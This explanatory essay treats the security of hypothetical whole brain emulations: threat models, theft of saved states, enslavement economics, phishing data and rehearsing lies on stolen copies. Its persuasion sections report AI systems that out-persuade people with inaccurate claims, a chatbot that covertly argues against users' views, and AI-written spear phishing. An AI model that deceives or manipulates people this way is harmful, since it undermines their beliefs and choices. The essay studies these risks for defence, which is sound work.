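# Securing whole brain emulations against manipulation and insider compromise

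## What a brain emulation is and how it could be compromised

A whole brain emulation is a running computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Neuroscientists are working towards it with animals, and economists and philosophers have argued for decades about the consequences of success. Little of that writing deals with security, even though an emulation would be unusually exposed, because it would be both a file that somebody could steal and a person whom somebody could lie to, frighten or win over.

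*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original by any means, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. A thief who stole an emulation would therefore get the person's memories, including passwords, rather than just an imitation of the person.

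### From a brain to a program

Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain to learn how the cells behave. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The result is a wiring map, or connectome. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and adjust the equations until the model's activity matches the recordings.

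The equations can be very simple. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, gave each of a fruit fly's 172,433 neurons a voltage that drifts back towards −52 millivolts when nothing happens. If incoming signals push the voltage past −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. When neuron A fires, the input to neuron B changes by

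s × n × 0.275 millivolts,

where n is the number of synapses (contact points) from A to B, and s is +1 if A excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. The wiring map supplies every n, and a prediction of each neuron's chemical transmitter supplies every s. A human emulation would need far richer equations, but it would share one feature with the fly. The mind would sit in memory as a very long table of numbers, and whoever could write to the table could change the mind.

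The operator, meaning whoever controls the computers, could also save the whole table at a given moment. The operator could then restart the emulation from that saved state next year, or start a thousand copies that all remember being the same person. The operator could also pause an emulation in the middle of a conversation, or run it slower or faster than a biological brain. The emulation would not feel any of this directly. Its only information about the outside world would be the data that the operator feeds to its sensory neurons, so it would depend on the operator even to know today's date.

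### Hanson's warnings

Hanson (1994) described most of these properties in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*. ("Upload" was then the word for an emulation.) The essay compares uploading to porting software. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding what it does. Similarly, engineers who understood only small pieces of brain could run a whole mind that they did not understand. A defender would then be guarding a mind that nobody can check by reading it.

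Hanson mainly wanted to predict wages and population, but his few lines on security cover much of the later debate. Pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions of enslaved copies and torture them into working in hidden places. The torture would leave no physical evidence. Uploads might also control their faces more consciously than people do, which would remove the involuntary signs that sometimes expose a liar, so uploads would need new ways to trust each other. Hanson expected them to be somewhat paranoid as a result. They might prefer physical bodies with "skulls" rigged to self-destruct when someone broke in, and without strong cryptography they might refuse to travel as data.

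Hanson also described how someone could change what an upload wants. They could apply the equivalent of a drug, or torture, look at the result, then restore the upload to the identical starting point and try something else. Hanson did not advocate this and suspected it would rarely be necessary, since human values vary enough for an investor to find people who already have convenient ones. He left open how the copies descended from one scanned person, a lineage, would treat each other. Some lineages might be very loyal and others might fight constantly.

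This reasoning concerns a technology that did not exist in 1994 and still does not. Hanson also supposed that artificial intelligence might prove so hard that uploads would arrive first, a premise that now looks weaker because AI has advanced much faster than brain scanning. The warning about piracy still applies without that premise, but the likely motive for theft changes. Cheap AI labour would weaken a thief's reason to put stolen copies to work, but it would not reduce the value of what a particular person knows or the authority that person holds.

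### Four routes to compromise

Suppose a company employs an emulated accountant who can release payments. Someone posing as the finance director writes that a supplier will collapse unless money goes out tonight, and the accountant sends it. This attack, which breaks no software, is an example of social engineering, the use of deception or persuasion to gain access or get people to act. A faithful emulation should be as vulnerable to it as the original person was, because copying someone's judgement also copies its weak points. *Whole brain emulation*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that emulations may inherit human motives, that humans can be untrustworthy and selfish, and that nobody knows whether those motives would stay the same in such a strange environment.

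An attacker can also control what the accountant perceives, which takes no persuasive skill. Suppose the accountant doubts the message and calls the director back. The attacker, who controls the connection, supplies a fake director with the right face and voice who confirms the order. A biological employee could walk to the director's office to check, but the emulation's surroundings are also data, so an attacker could fake those too.

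Two hand-written rules link the fly model to its simulated body. One turns smells and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and the other turns the firing of leg neurons into movement. In a small demonstration, Minnick and colleagues set the signal for approaching objects to zero without changing the network itself. The fly, which had avoided walls completely, then spent 233 steps in contact with them. It also reached an average of 0.3 out of three odour sources, down from all three.

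An attacker who can write to the stored mind may skip the deception and edit the accountant, weakening whatever in that brain produces unease about odd requests. Minnick and colleagues made a comparable edit to a simulated fly brain. They weakened 8,377 connections, fewer than one in a thousand, by imposing a training signal modelled on dopamine, a chemical that flies use in learning. Before the edit, all 20 simulated flies walked to an odour; afterwards, they all turned away from it. This result depended on how the researchers translated brain activity into turning. With a cruder rule, 19 of the 20 altered flies still reached the odour. The edit also depended on decades of experiments that had identified which synapses store a fly's learned aversions. Nobody has identified the equivalent synapses for human suspicion or loyalty, so an early attacker would more plausibly use the crude method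 in Hanson's essay (change something, watch, restart) than a precise edit.

The attacker can also go through someone other than the accountant. For example, a technician who makes the nightly backups might take a bribe and carry one out of the building. An insider is a person or emulation who misuses authorised access, whether by choice, under pressure or because someone has deceived them. The insider could even be another copy of the victim. Insider attacks and persuasion can make each other easier, since a persuader could practise on the stolen backup.

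### The technology in late 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring roughly ten times but still cannot record all of its cells at once. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the best recordings capture about half the neurons, and the worms are held still because a crawling worm bends and twists faster than tracking software can follow. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, describe the worm simulation BAAIWorm as a detailed model of one sensorimotor circuit, coupled to a simulated body and surroundings. *The embodied brain* (2026) singles out one achievement of such work, that the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target as real worms do.

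Work on the fruit fly has moved faster. In 2024 a group at Berkeley ran a model of the whole fly brain that predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, although most of the model stayed inactive. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model from this line of work to a simulated body, which stretched its legs, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports the company's claim that this was the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. The largest brain map so far came out on September 3. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents it as joint work with the Janelia research campus. The map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly and, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, contains more than 166,000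 neurons.

The map was free for anyone to use. Leong (2026) describes in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* how, within days, a software engineer had turned it into a running network and connected it to the video game *Doom*. The engineer fed each frame of the game to the fly's visual neurons and sent a pulse to two dopamine cells whenever the player took damage. Others put the same network into *Super Mario 64*. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* rightly objects that this was not a fly playing a game, since the developers chose which cells would trigger which commands. But in about a week, and without breaking any rule, strangers had copied a nervous system, decided what it would see and sent it punishment signals. A leaked saved state of a human emulation would be open to the same treatment.

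None of these models reproduces a fly faithfully. Minnick and colleagues ran theirs in October 2026 without tuning it to the task, and it found 95 per cent of the odour sources in its test arenas, against 18 per cent for a version with shuffled wiring. Yet only seven of 15 well-understood pathways fully passed the team's test. In the untuned network, about 68 per cent of the cells that encode smells fired in response to any given odour, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The model also lacks electrical synapses, spontaneous activity and the chemical signals that shift a brain from one mode to another.

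No complete map of the mouse brain exists. The largest dense reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Simulations are much bigger than the maps behind them. One covers the whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons, and *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain, on a Chinese supercomputer. Its wiring comes from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot show individual synapses, and the program regenerates connections by rule as needed instead of storing them. It shows that a computer can run a simulation of this size, but the simulation contains no one's memories. Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue at the necessary resolution and have fully checked 104 of its roughly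 16,000 neurons.

Even a perfect wiring map would leave out the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, and this may be the hardest gap to close. Those changes turn experience into memory and habit. A model with frozen synapses might answer a question sensibly, but it could not remember the conversation the next morning. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but the slow changes are harder to observe. Microscopes that resolve single synapses need dead tissue, so they can image each synapse only once, and recordings from living brains typically last minutes to hours. Zanichelli and colleagues place full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, at the emulation end of their scale from simulation to emulation, and no model they rated scores highly on every dimension.

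Small errors in these rules would probably matter. Antidepressants, hormones and lost sleep all act on the processes these rules describe, and they change how people learn and feel without making them incoherent. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might pass for the original on its first day but gradually diverge from it over a month. Its guards would have trouble telling a modelling error from an intruder's changes.

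Forecasts of when brain emulation will arrive are uncertain. Schons expects a well-validated model of a fly-sized brain within three to eight years, a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a first human emulation by the late 2040s, with an error of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. These are guesses informed by trends and dozens of conversations with experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a later estimate, with about a 50 per cent chance of human emulation by 2064.

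AI could shorten these timelines. Schons doubts that it will do so dramatically, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be cut, stained and imaged, but also reports that a Google tool has already cut the human labour of checking traced neurons, long the most expensive step, by a factor of about 80. Schons also cautions that researchers will have to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulations will probably be generic, with no particular person's memories or character. This matters more for security, because it means an emulation with a specific person's secrets and loyalties is further off than the headline dates.

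### What can stand in for evidence

Nobody has ever attacked or defended a human emulation, so every claim about how to secure one rests on analogy, and some analogies are much better than others. Organisations that guard secrets have records of trusted people who sold or leaked them. Those records apply directly to an operator's staff, but they apply to emulations only as far as emulations continue to behave like people. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how far a conversation can change someone's beliefs, but they could not rewind their subjects and try again, so their results may understate what an attacker with a saved state could do. Computer security has tested methods for protecting files and keys, and a long history of how those methods fail, but the methods were designed for data that an attacker cannot persuade to help.

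## Deciding what to protect and from whom

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which states what they want to protect, from whom, and what each attacker can do. The closest published work concerns devices that connect living brains to computers. *Privacy, Security and Trust in the Internet of Neurons* (2018) lists questions that a threat model for such devices has to answer, including whether the attacker is an outsider, an insider, the router that carries the signals, or the connected person. The last possibility also applies to emulations, since the emulated accountant who can release payments might decide to steal them.

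What to protect in an emulation, and from whom, also depends on who is asking. The company wants to protect its money, which the accountant might steal. The accountant wants to protect their own mind and sees the company as a possible intruder. Both want to keep criminals out, but they would disagree about whether the company may read the accountant's memories. If the company drew up the threat model alone, it would probably not list itself as a possible attacker.

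### Assets and attackers

A saved state of the emulated accountant is the most obvious target, because it contains everything the accountant knew when it was saved. The company can change the passwords after a theft, but it cannot change the accountant's memories, habits and fears, which a thief could study for decades. An attacker could also edit the running process, or use the sensory channel to fake what the accountant sees and hears, so both are assets to protect too.

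Keys are secret numbers that unlock encrypted saved states or prove that a message came from the accountant. Private memories need separate protection because they can leak in conversation even if no files are stolen. The accountant's authority to release payments also needs protection, since a criminal may want only that.

The table shows how each attacker could reach each asset if the emulation ran on ordinary servers. Its entries rest on argument.

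| Attacker | Saved states | Running process | Sensory channel | Keys | Private memories | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside criminals | Break in or bribe staff | Break in | Send messages, as any outsider can; break in to fake more | Break in or bribe staff | Trick the emulation into talking | Deceive or threaten the emulation |
| States | As criminals, or order the operator to hand them over | As criminals, or tamper with hardware before delivery | As criminals, or order the operator to help | As criminals, or order the operator to hand them over | Question a seized copy | As criminals, or put legal pressure on the operator |
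| Operator | Full access | Full access | Full access | Full access, even to keys the emulation uses in its head | Question a copy | Fake an order, or use a more obedient copy |
| Staff | Backup technicians | System administrators | Network engineers | Whoever looks after the keys | Anyone who talks to the emulation | Supervisors who give it orders |
| Other emulations | Only with a technical job | Only with a technical job | Talk to it | Copies from the same lineage know any it memorised before they split | Copies from the same lineage share the earlier ones | Persuade it or impersonate it |
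| The emulation itself | Only with a technical job | Only with a technical job | Chooses whom to answer, but cannot check what it sees | Any it has memorised | Full access | Full access |

The operator can access everything, and an emulation could not prevent this by encrypting its own thoughts. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) considers people who suspect they live in a simulation and want to hide something from whoever runs it. Because the simulators have physical control of the computer, they can pause it, take the data about to be encrypted, process it some other way and feed back whatever they like. The paper makes this argument about quantum cryptography, but ordinary encryption would fail in the same way. If the accountant composed a letter to a lawyer and encrypted it mentally, the operator could read the letter just before the encryption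 began. Special hardware or the law might restrain the operator, but the accountant would have to take both on trust.

States have more ways to break in than criminals do, and attacks on ordinary organisations provide some evidence of this. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, attackers installed backdoors in 18,000 organisations and then used them against more than 200 selected targets, including Microsoft and Cisco. An emulation's operator would presumably also buy software from outside suppliers.

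An attacker can also use one asset to reach another. A criminal who bribes a backup technician for a saved state could question the copy until it gives up a password, then use the password to send the original a convincing order. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that read or stimulate the brain, describes similar technical chains. For example, an attacker might use a stolen credential to forge the proof that a device is running genuine software, defeating the check meant to detect tampered parts. The survey also treats the brain as a target, both as a physical system and as a mind, and notes that neuroscientists are very unsure how the two correspond.

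### Why emulations would fear mind theft

In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to fear "mind theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Investments are at risk because an employer in this economy trains one copy and then makes many more from it to spread the cost of training. A thief who took a single trained copy would get the benefit of all that training without paying for it.

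In this forecast, some emulations would let anyone copy and run them. They might be popular, but they would be poorly suited to jobs like accounting, because anyone could test lies on a private copy until one worked, then use it on the copy with access to the money. An employer would therefore have reason to keep an emulation's saved states secret even if the emulated person didn't mind them being public.

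Backups protect an emulation against accidents, but they make secrecy harder because each copy is another that a thief could steal. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, or at least 144 copies in the 12-hour working day he also predicts.

Hanson is less worried about slavery than about theft in general. He argues that competition would push almost all wages down to no more than about four times the cost of the hardware, so an owner would save little by not paying wages. This may be too reassuring. If a wage were four times the hardware cost, an owner who paid only for the hardware would keep three quarters of the wage.

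The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Hanson at Econlib (2016), thinks that owners would have a strong motive to enslave emulations. Law and morality aside, he argues, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners do not know how much each worker can really do. With emulations, an owner could find out by making a few dozen copies, telling them that their lives depend on their results, and recording what they achieve. The owner could then threaten all the other copies with terrible pain if they do worse. The owner could also choose docile people to copy in the first place. Whether this would be profitable depends on whether frightened people do better work over a long career, and neither economist has evidence about that for emulations.

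Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes Hanson as putting the odds of the book's exact scenario far below one in a thousand. Hanson expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of futures that meet the book's main assumptions, and in at least 10 per cent of all futures. One of the main assumptions is the doubtful one from the 1994 essay, that emulations will arrive before AI reaches human ability.

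### Attackers, defenders and stolen computing time

Mind theft endangers the person copied, but Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, ask whether emulation could be catastrophic for everyone else. They conclude that the answer depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

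An emulation needs a saved state and a computer, so once saved states exist, anyone who gets more computing time can run more people. A gang that hijacks computers to send spam today could instead use them to run emulations of skilled hackers, who would break into more computers and run more copies of themselves. A small country could gain a large workforce, or something like an army, without its neighbours seeing anyone move, so they would have a reason to attack before that happened. If nobody could steal computing time, a group could run only as many emulations as it could pay for, and its rivals could estimate the number from its purchases of chips and electricity.

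Eckersley and Sandberg argue that openness makes emulation safer under the same condition, that the computers running it can be kept secure. By openness they mean open scientific methods and free, open-source software, not the publication of anyone's mind. Openness likely helps partly because many groups could then develop emulation at the same pace, so no single government or company would get it alone, and outsiders could look for faults in the code. Someone who downloaded the software would still have to buy the computers.

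Eckersley and Sandberg warn that openness may do more harm than good if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. A gang that can hijack a million machines but has no emulation software can use them only for ordinary crime. Publishing the software would let every such gang run emulations on the machines it hijacks. Secrecy would not be a very strong defence, because thieves could steal the software, but it might delay them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because there are some arguments that computers can be made secure.

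They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would limit how many emulations anyone could run and how fast, making the effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because this would increase the number of emulations at the start. A larger starting population would presumably make it harder for one lineage to dominate. Both suggestions assume that society uses the extra time to adapt.

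The discussion so far is argument, but criminals do steal computing time. *Botcoin: Monetizing Stolen Cycles*, by Danny Huang and colleagues, examines criminals who mined Bitcoin on other people's computers. Mining suited them because it needed no extra infrastructure, whereas emptying bank accounts requires a network of people to move the money. Alex Snoeren, a co-author, thought that very profitable mining could reinvigorate the malware industry. If running stolen emulations ever paid better than mining, criminals would already control computers to run them on.

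Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015) that engineers would have to rebuild hardware from the ground up to make it truly secure. Most devices leak information through the time they take to run code, the power they use and the radio signals they give off. They also contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has rigorously re-engineered against modern attacks. His view fits with the hope expressed in the paper that computers can be made secure, but it suggests that the open policy should wait for better hardware.

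Eckersley also asked whether everyone should rely on one strong system or use many different ones, and regarded the question as unsettled. A single well-funded system can be very hard to break into, but anyone who does break in gets everything it protects. The choice would matter a great deal to a company whose emulations all ran on the same software.

Since then, both attackers and defenders have started using AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could change the contest, and finds that some help attackers, some help defenders, and the field is too varied for one overall answer. Years earlier, a reader on a science-fiction forum made a related objection in the thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, which singles out a scenario from the paper called "The Attacker Always Wins". The reader suggested that capable non-human AI could probably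 hack or enslave an emulation easily. Capable AI has arrived before emulations, so defenders cannot assume that the attackers will be human hackers.

### What a thief would need to run a copy

Size also affects whether a stolen emulation is useful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are high-end Nvidia chips, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. The main constraint is memory. The strengths and connections of the synapses would take up 3 to 5 petabytes, all of which must stay accessible to the processors even when most of the brain is inactive.

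Taking 4 petabytes as the size, the time to copy a saved state over a network is

4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 3.2 million seconds,

or about 37 days at 10 gigabits a second. At 100 gigabits a second it is 3.7 days. Either transfer would give a watchful operator time to notice. The same data fits on 134 drives of 30 terabytes each, however, and a technician who could fill the drives in parallel would need only a day or two. If the backups were already on drives, the technician could simply take them away in a van.

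Running the copy is harder. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. This may be too low, because 20,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold only 1.6 petabytes. The estimate seems to assume that engineers can shrink a 4-petabyte emulation to less than half its size. Without shrinking, the emulation would need 50,000 chips and cost $100,000 an hour.

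The annual cost matters to a thief who wants an emulation as a worker, but almost no one would want one at these prices. In the essay's estimate, a senior professional costs about $200 an hour, and an emulation costs 40 to 200 times that for each hour of work, even if it runs at up to five times human speed. Caplan's experiment with a few dozen copies would also be expensive, at about $1.4 million an hour for 36 copies.

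A thief who wants a secret needs much less time. An hour of questioning costs $40,000 and a full day just under $1 million, which is cheap if the accountant knows how to move $50 million. The thief would also have to find 20,000 linked chips and explain their intended use to the owner. Governments with large computing centres and the biggest cloud and AI companies could do this. A criminal gang probably could not, but it could sell the drives to a government or demand a ransom without running the copy.

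Hijacked home computers would be a poor substitute. If each had 8 gigabytes of memory to spare, the thief would need 500,000 of them. The machines would also have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and a round trip over the internet takes about 50 milliseconds. The emulation would run about 500 times too slowly, so an hour of questioning would take three weeks, even if no machines dropped out. Stolen computing time is therefore a weak worry for early emulations, which supports Eckersley and Sandberg's view that slow processors make the technology safer.

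The operator faces none of these obstacles because it already has the saved states, the chips and the software. A staff member with the right access could start a second copy on the same machines without moving any data, although 20,000 busy chips would be hard to hide. At first, the main threats to a saved state would therefore come from the operator, its staff and a few governments. Outside criminals would do better to try deceiving the running emulation than to go after its saved state.

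Compression could change this quickly. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities is roughly a thousand times lower than the essay's figure for simulating its biology. This gap suggests that large savings may be possible, but it does not show that anyone can achieve them. The table shows what would happen if size and running cost fell together.

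| Reduction | Size | Copying time at 10 gigabits a second | 30-terabyte drives | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 petabytes | 37 days | 134 | $40,000 | $350 million |
| 100 times | 40 terabytes | 9 hours | 2 | $400 | $3.5 million |
| 1,000 times | 4 terabytes | 53 minutes | 1 | $40 | $350,000 |

After a hundredfold reduction, a technician could carry the emulated accountant out in a coat pocket, and a small gang could afford long interrogations. After a thousandfold reduction, a stolen copy would be cheaper than the professional it imitated, though AI might do the same work for less. The essay's author guesses that engineers could cheaply reproduce a few seconds of a person's behaviour but doubts that they could reproduce months of it. A thief might accept a worse copy than an employer would, because someone who wants to know which lie will work on the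 accountant tonight does not need a copy that stays accurate for months.

Falling prices would have a similar effect even without compression, because a thief can wait. If the hourly cost halved every two years (an illustrative assumption), it would fall from $40,000 to about $220 in 15 years and to about $40 in 20. The passwords on the drives would be useless by then, but the thief could still torture the person, learn the secrets of people the person knew, or practise deceiving later copies still at work. An operator who makes a saved state therefore has to protect it from the computers that thieves will own decades later, or delete it.

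## How an emulated person could be persuaded, deceived or altered

A faithful emulation of the accountant would start out about as easy to fool as the accountant was. Some of the best evidence on how easy that is comes from phishing, in which emails trick people into clicking a link or typing in a password. Many employers send fake phishing emails to their own staff and record who falls for them.

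### How often employees fall for fake attacks

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tracked 19,789 employees of a San Diego hospital system for eight months in 2023. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month. In the first month 9.7 per cent clicked on the link, and by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once. Click rates varied widely with the story used as a lure. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on the link in an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on the link in one about vacation policy.

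Training made much less difference. Four randomly chosen groups saw training material whenever they clicked, and a fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger effect at a company with over 1,300 staff, where susceptibility fell by 52 per cent in six to eight months. Ho and colleagues' result is stronger evidence on training because their untrained group received the same emails as the trained groups. Without that comparison, clicks could also fall because later emails were less tempting.

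Even at the company with the better result, at least 35.5 per cent of employees fell for an email at least once. During hiring periods, new employees were less than 10 per cent of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks. An emulation restarted from an old saved state might be vulnerable for a similar reason, since it would not know who currently worked at the company or what a normal request looked like.

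Clicking a link is a much smaller mistake than sending money. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5 per cent of the emails, but in the campaigns that could record a typed password, only 3 per cent entered one. An accountant whose job includes being suspicious of payment requests would presumably do better.

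Attackers can improve their odds by learning about the target. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used AI to write emails based on people's public social media posts. In a small user study, the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious participants found it (a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails). The participants were rating emails rather than handling them on a busy day at work. Still, a thief with a saved state could draw on far more than social media posts, including things the accountant has never told anyone.

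### What AI persuaders have achieved

Phishing usually relies on a moment's inattention, but an attacker could also try to change the accountant's mind in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win cash prizes.

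The AI won largely by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

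The attacker needs the accountant to act, and changing someone's opinion does not always change their behaviour. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and AI raised about 21 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviour. But giving away a small bonus is much easier than breaking an employer's rules, so these results give little indication of how often an accountant would agree to break them.

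Laboratory results may also exaggerate how well persuasion works in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to chatbots for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology.

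This is reassuring about outsiders, who can only send the accountant messages and hope for replies. But anyone who controls what the accountant sees and hears can force a conversation, so the 21-point result is the better guide to what an operator or a thief with a stolen copy could do.

Warning the accountant might not help much. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories. Some were told beforehand that it would try to persuade them. The warning did not detectably weaken the effect, but stopping the AI from using facts and reasoned counterarguments did. The AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so a warning might work better against someone who has to defend a lie.

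An attacker may only need to make the accountant less sure of something. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to raise their confidence failed. If the same holds outside politics, an attacker could more easily make the accountant doubt that a payment rule applies tonight than win them over to a criminal's cause.

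### Rehearsing on a copy

*Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI persuader can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will work best. An attacker with a copy of the accountant could test lies on the copy instead of predicting which would work, and restart it after each failure so that it remembered none of the earlier attempts.

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

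1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3 per cent after three attempts and about 95 per cent after 300.

Someone attacking the original directly probably wouldn't get many attempts, because people report suspicious messages, but a copy that the thief is running has nobody to report to. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff reported 5.6 per cent of the fake emails. At that rate, the chance of at least one report would be 16 per cent after three emails, about 50 per cent after 12, and nearly 100 per cent after 300.

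Rehearsal would be expensive at first. If each attempt took 14 minutes, 300 attempts would take 70 hours and cost $2.8 million at the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour. An attacker might pay that to steal $50 million. If engineers made emulations a thousand times cheaper to run, the same rehearsal would cost $2,800.

The 95 per cent figure is only the chance of fooling the copy. The chance that the same lie then fools the original depends on why 1 per cent of attempts succeed. If one lie in 100 works on this accountant every time, the attacker only has to find it. If every lie has a 1 per cent chance because the accountant is occasionally distracted, the lie that fooled the copy is no more likely than any other to fool the original. The table covers these two cases and one in between, assuming that the original is in the same state as the copy and that the attacker gets one attempt on the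 original.

| Why 1% of attempts succeed | Chance of fooling the copy in 300 attempts | Chance that the same lie fools the original | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lie in 100 always works | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| One lie in 50 works half the time | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Every lie works one time in 100 | 95% | 1% | 1% |

The attacker could find out which case applies by repeating the successful lie on the copy with small changes, such as a different time of day. The wide range of click rates in San Diego suggests that the choice of lie matters a lot across a whole workforce, but it does not show that the same person would fall for the same lie twice, which the attacker needs to know.

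The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but the phishing data show that they are not. The San Diego employees received about 7.5 emails each and clicked on 12.7 per cent of them. If every email had carried the same independent chance of a click for every employee, about 64 per cent of employees would have clicked at least once, but only 56 per cent did. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who had not. They attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people, and between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of it to the experience of clicking.

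People differ in how easily they are fooled, which limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose half of all accountants would fall for 2 per cent of lies and the other half would never fall for any. The average would still be 1 per cent, but 300 attempts on each accountant would fool only about half of them. But a thief who had stolen copies of several people could find out which one was easiest to fool and attack only that one.

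The original person keeps changing after the theft. Within a week, the accountant may have met the real finance director, read a warning about fraud or become more tired. Such changes will probably spoil some lies more than others. A lie that depends on recent office gossip will soon stop working, but one that exploits a lifelong fear of letting people down may work for years.

### Experiments on steering people's choices

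Researchers have practised manipulation on a model of human choices, though nobody can yet practise on a copy of a human being. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a small neural network to predict what people would do next in a simple task. They used a method that Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had applied to patients with depression and healthy volunteers. The 2020 study then trained a second program, the adversary, against the network until it was good at steering the network's choices, and finally tested it on real people.

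In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth a cent. The adversary decided in advance which square would pay on each turn. It tried to steer people towards a target square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It mostly placed the target's rewards on turns when people were likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to choose that one. People chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the adversary had no effect. In practice runs against the network, the figure was 76 per cent.

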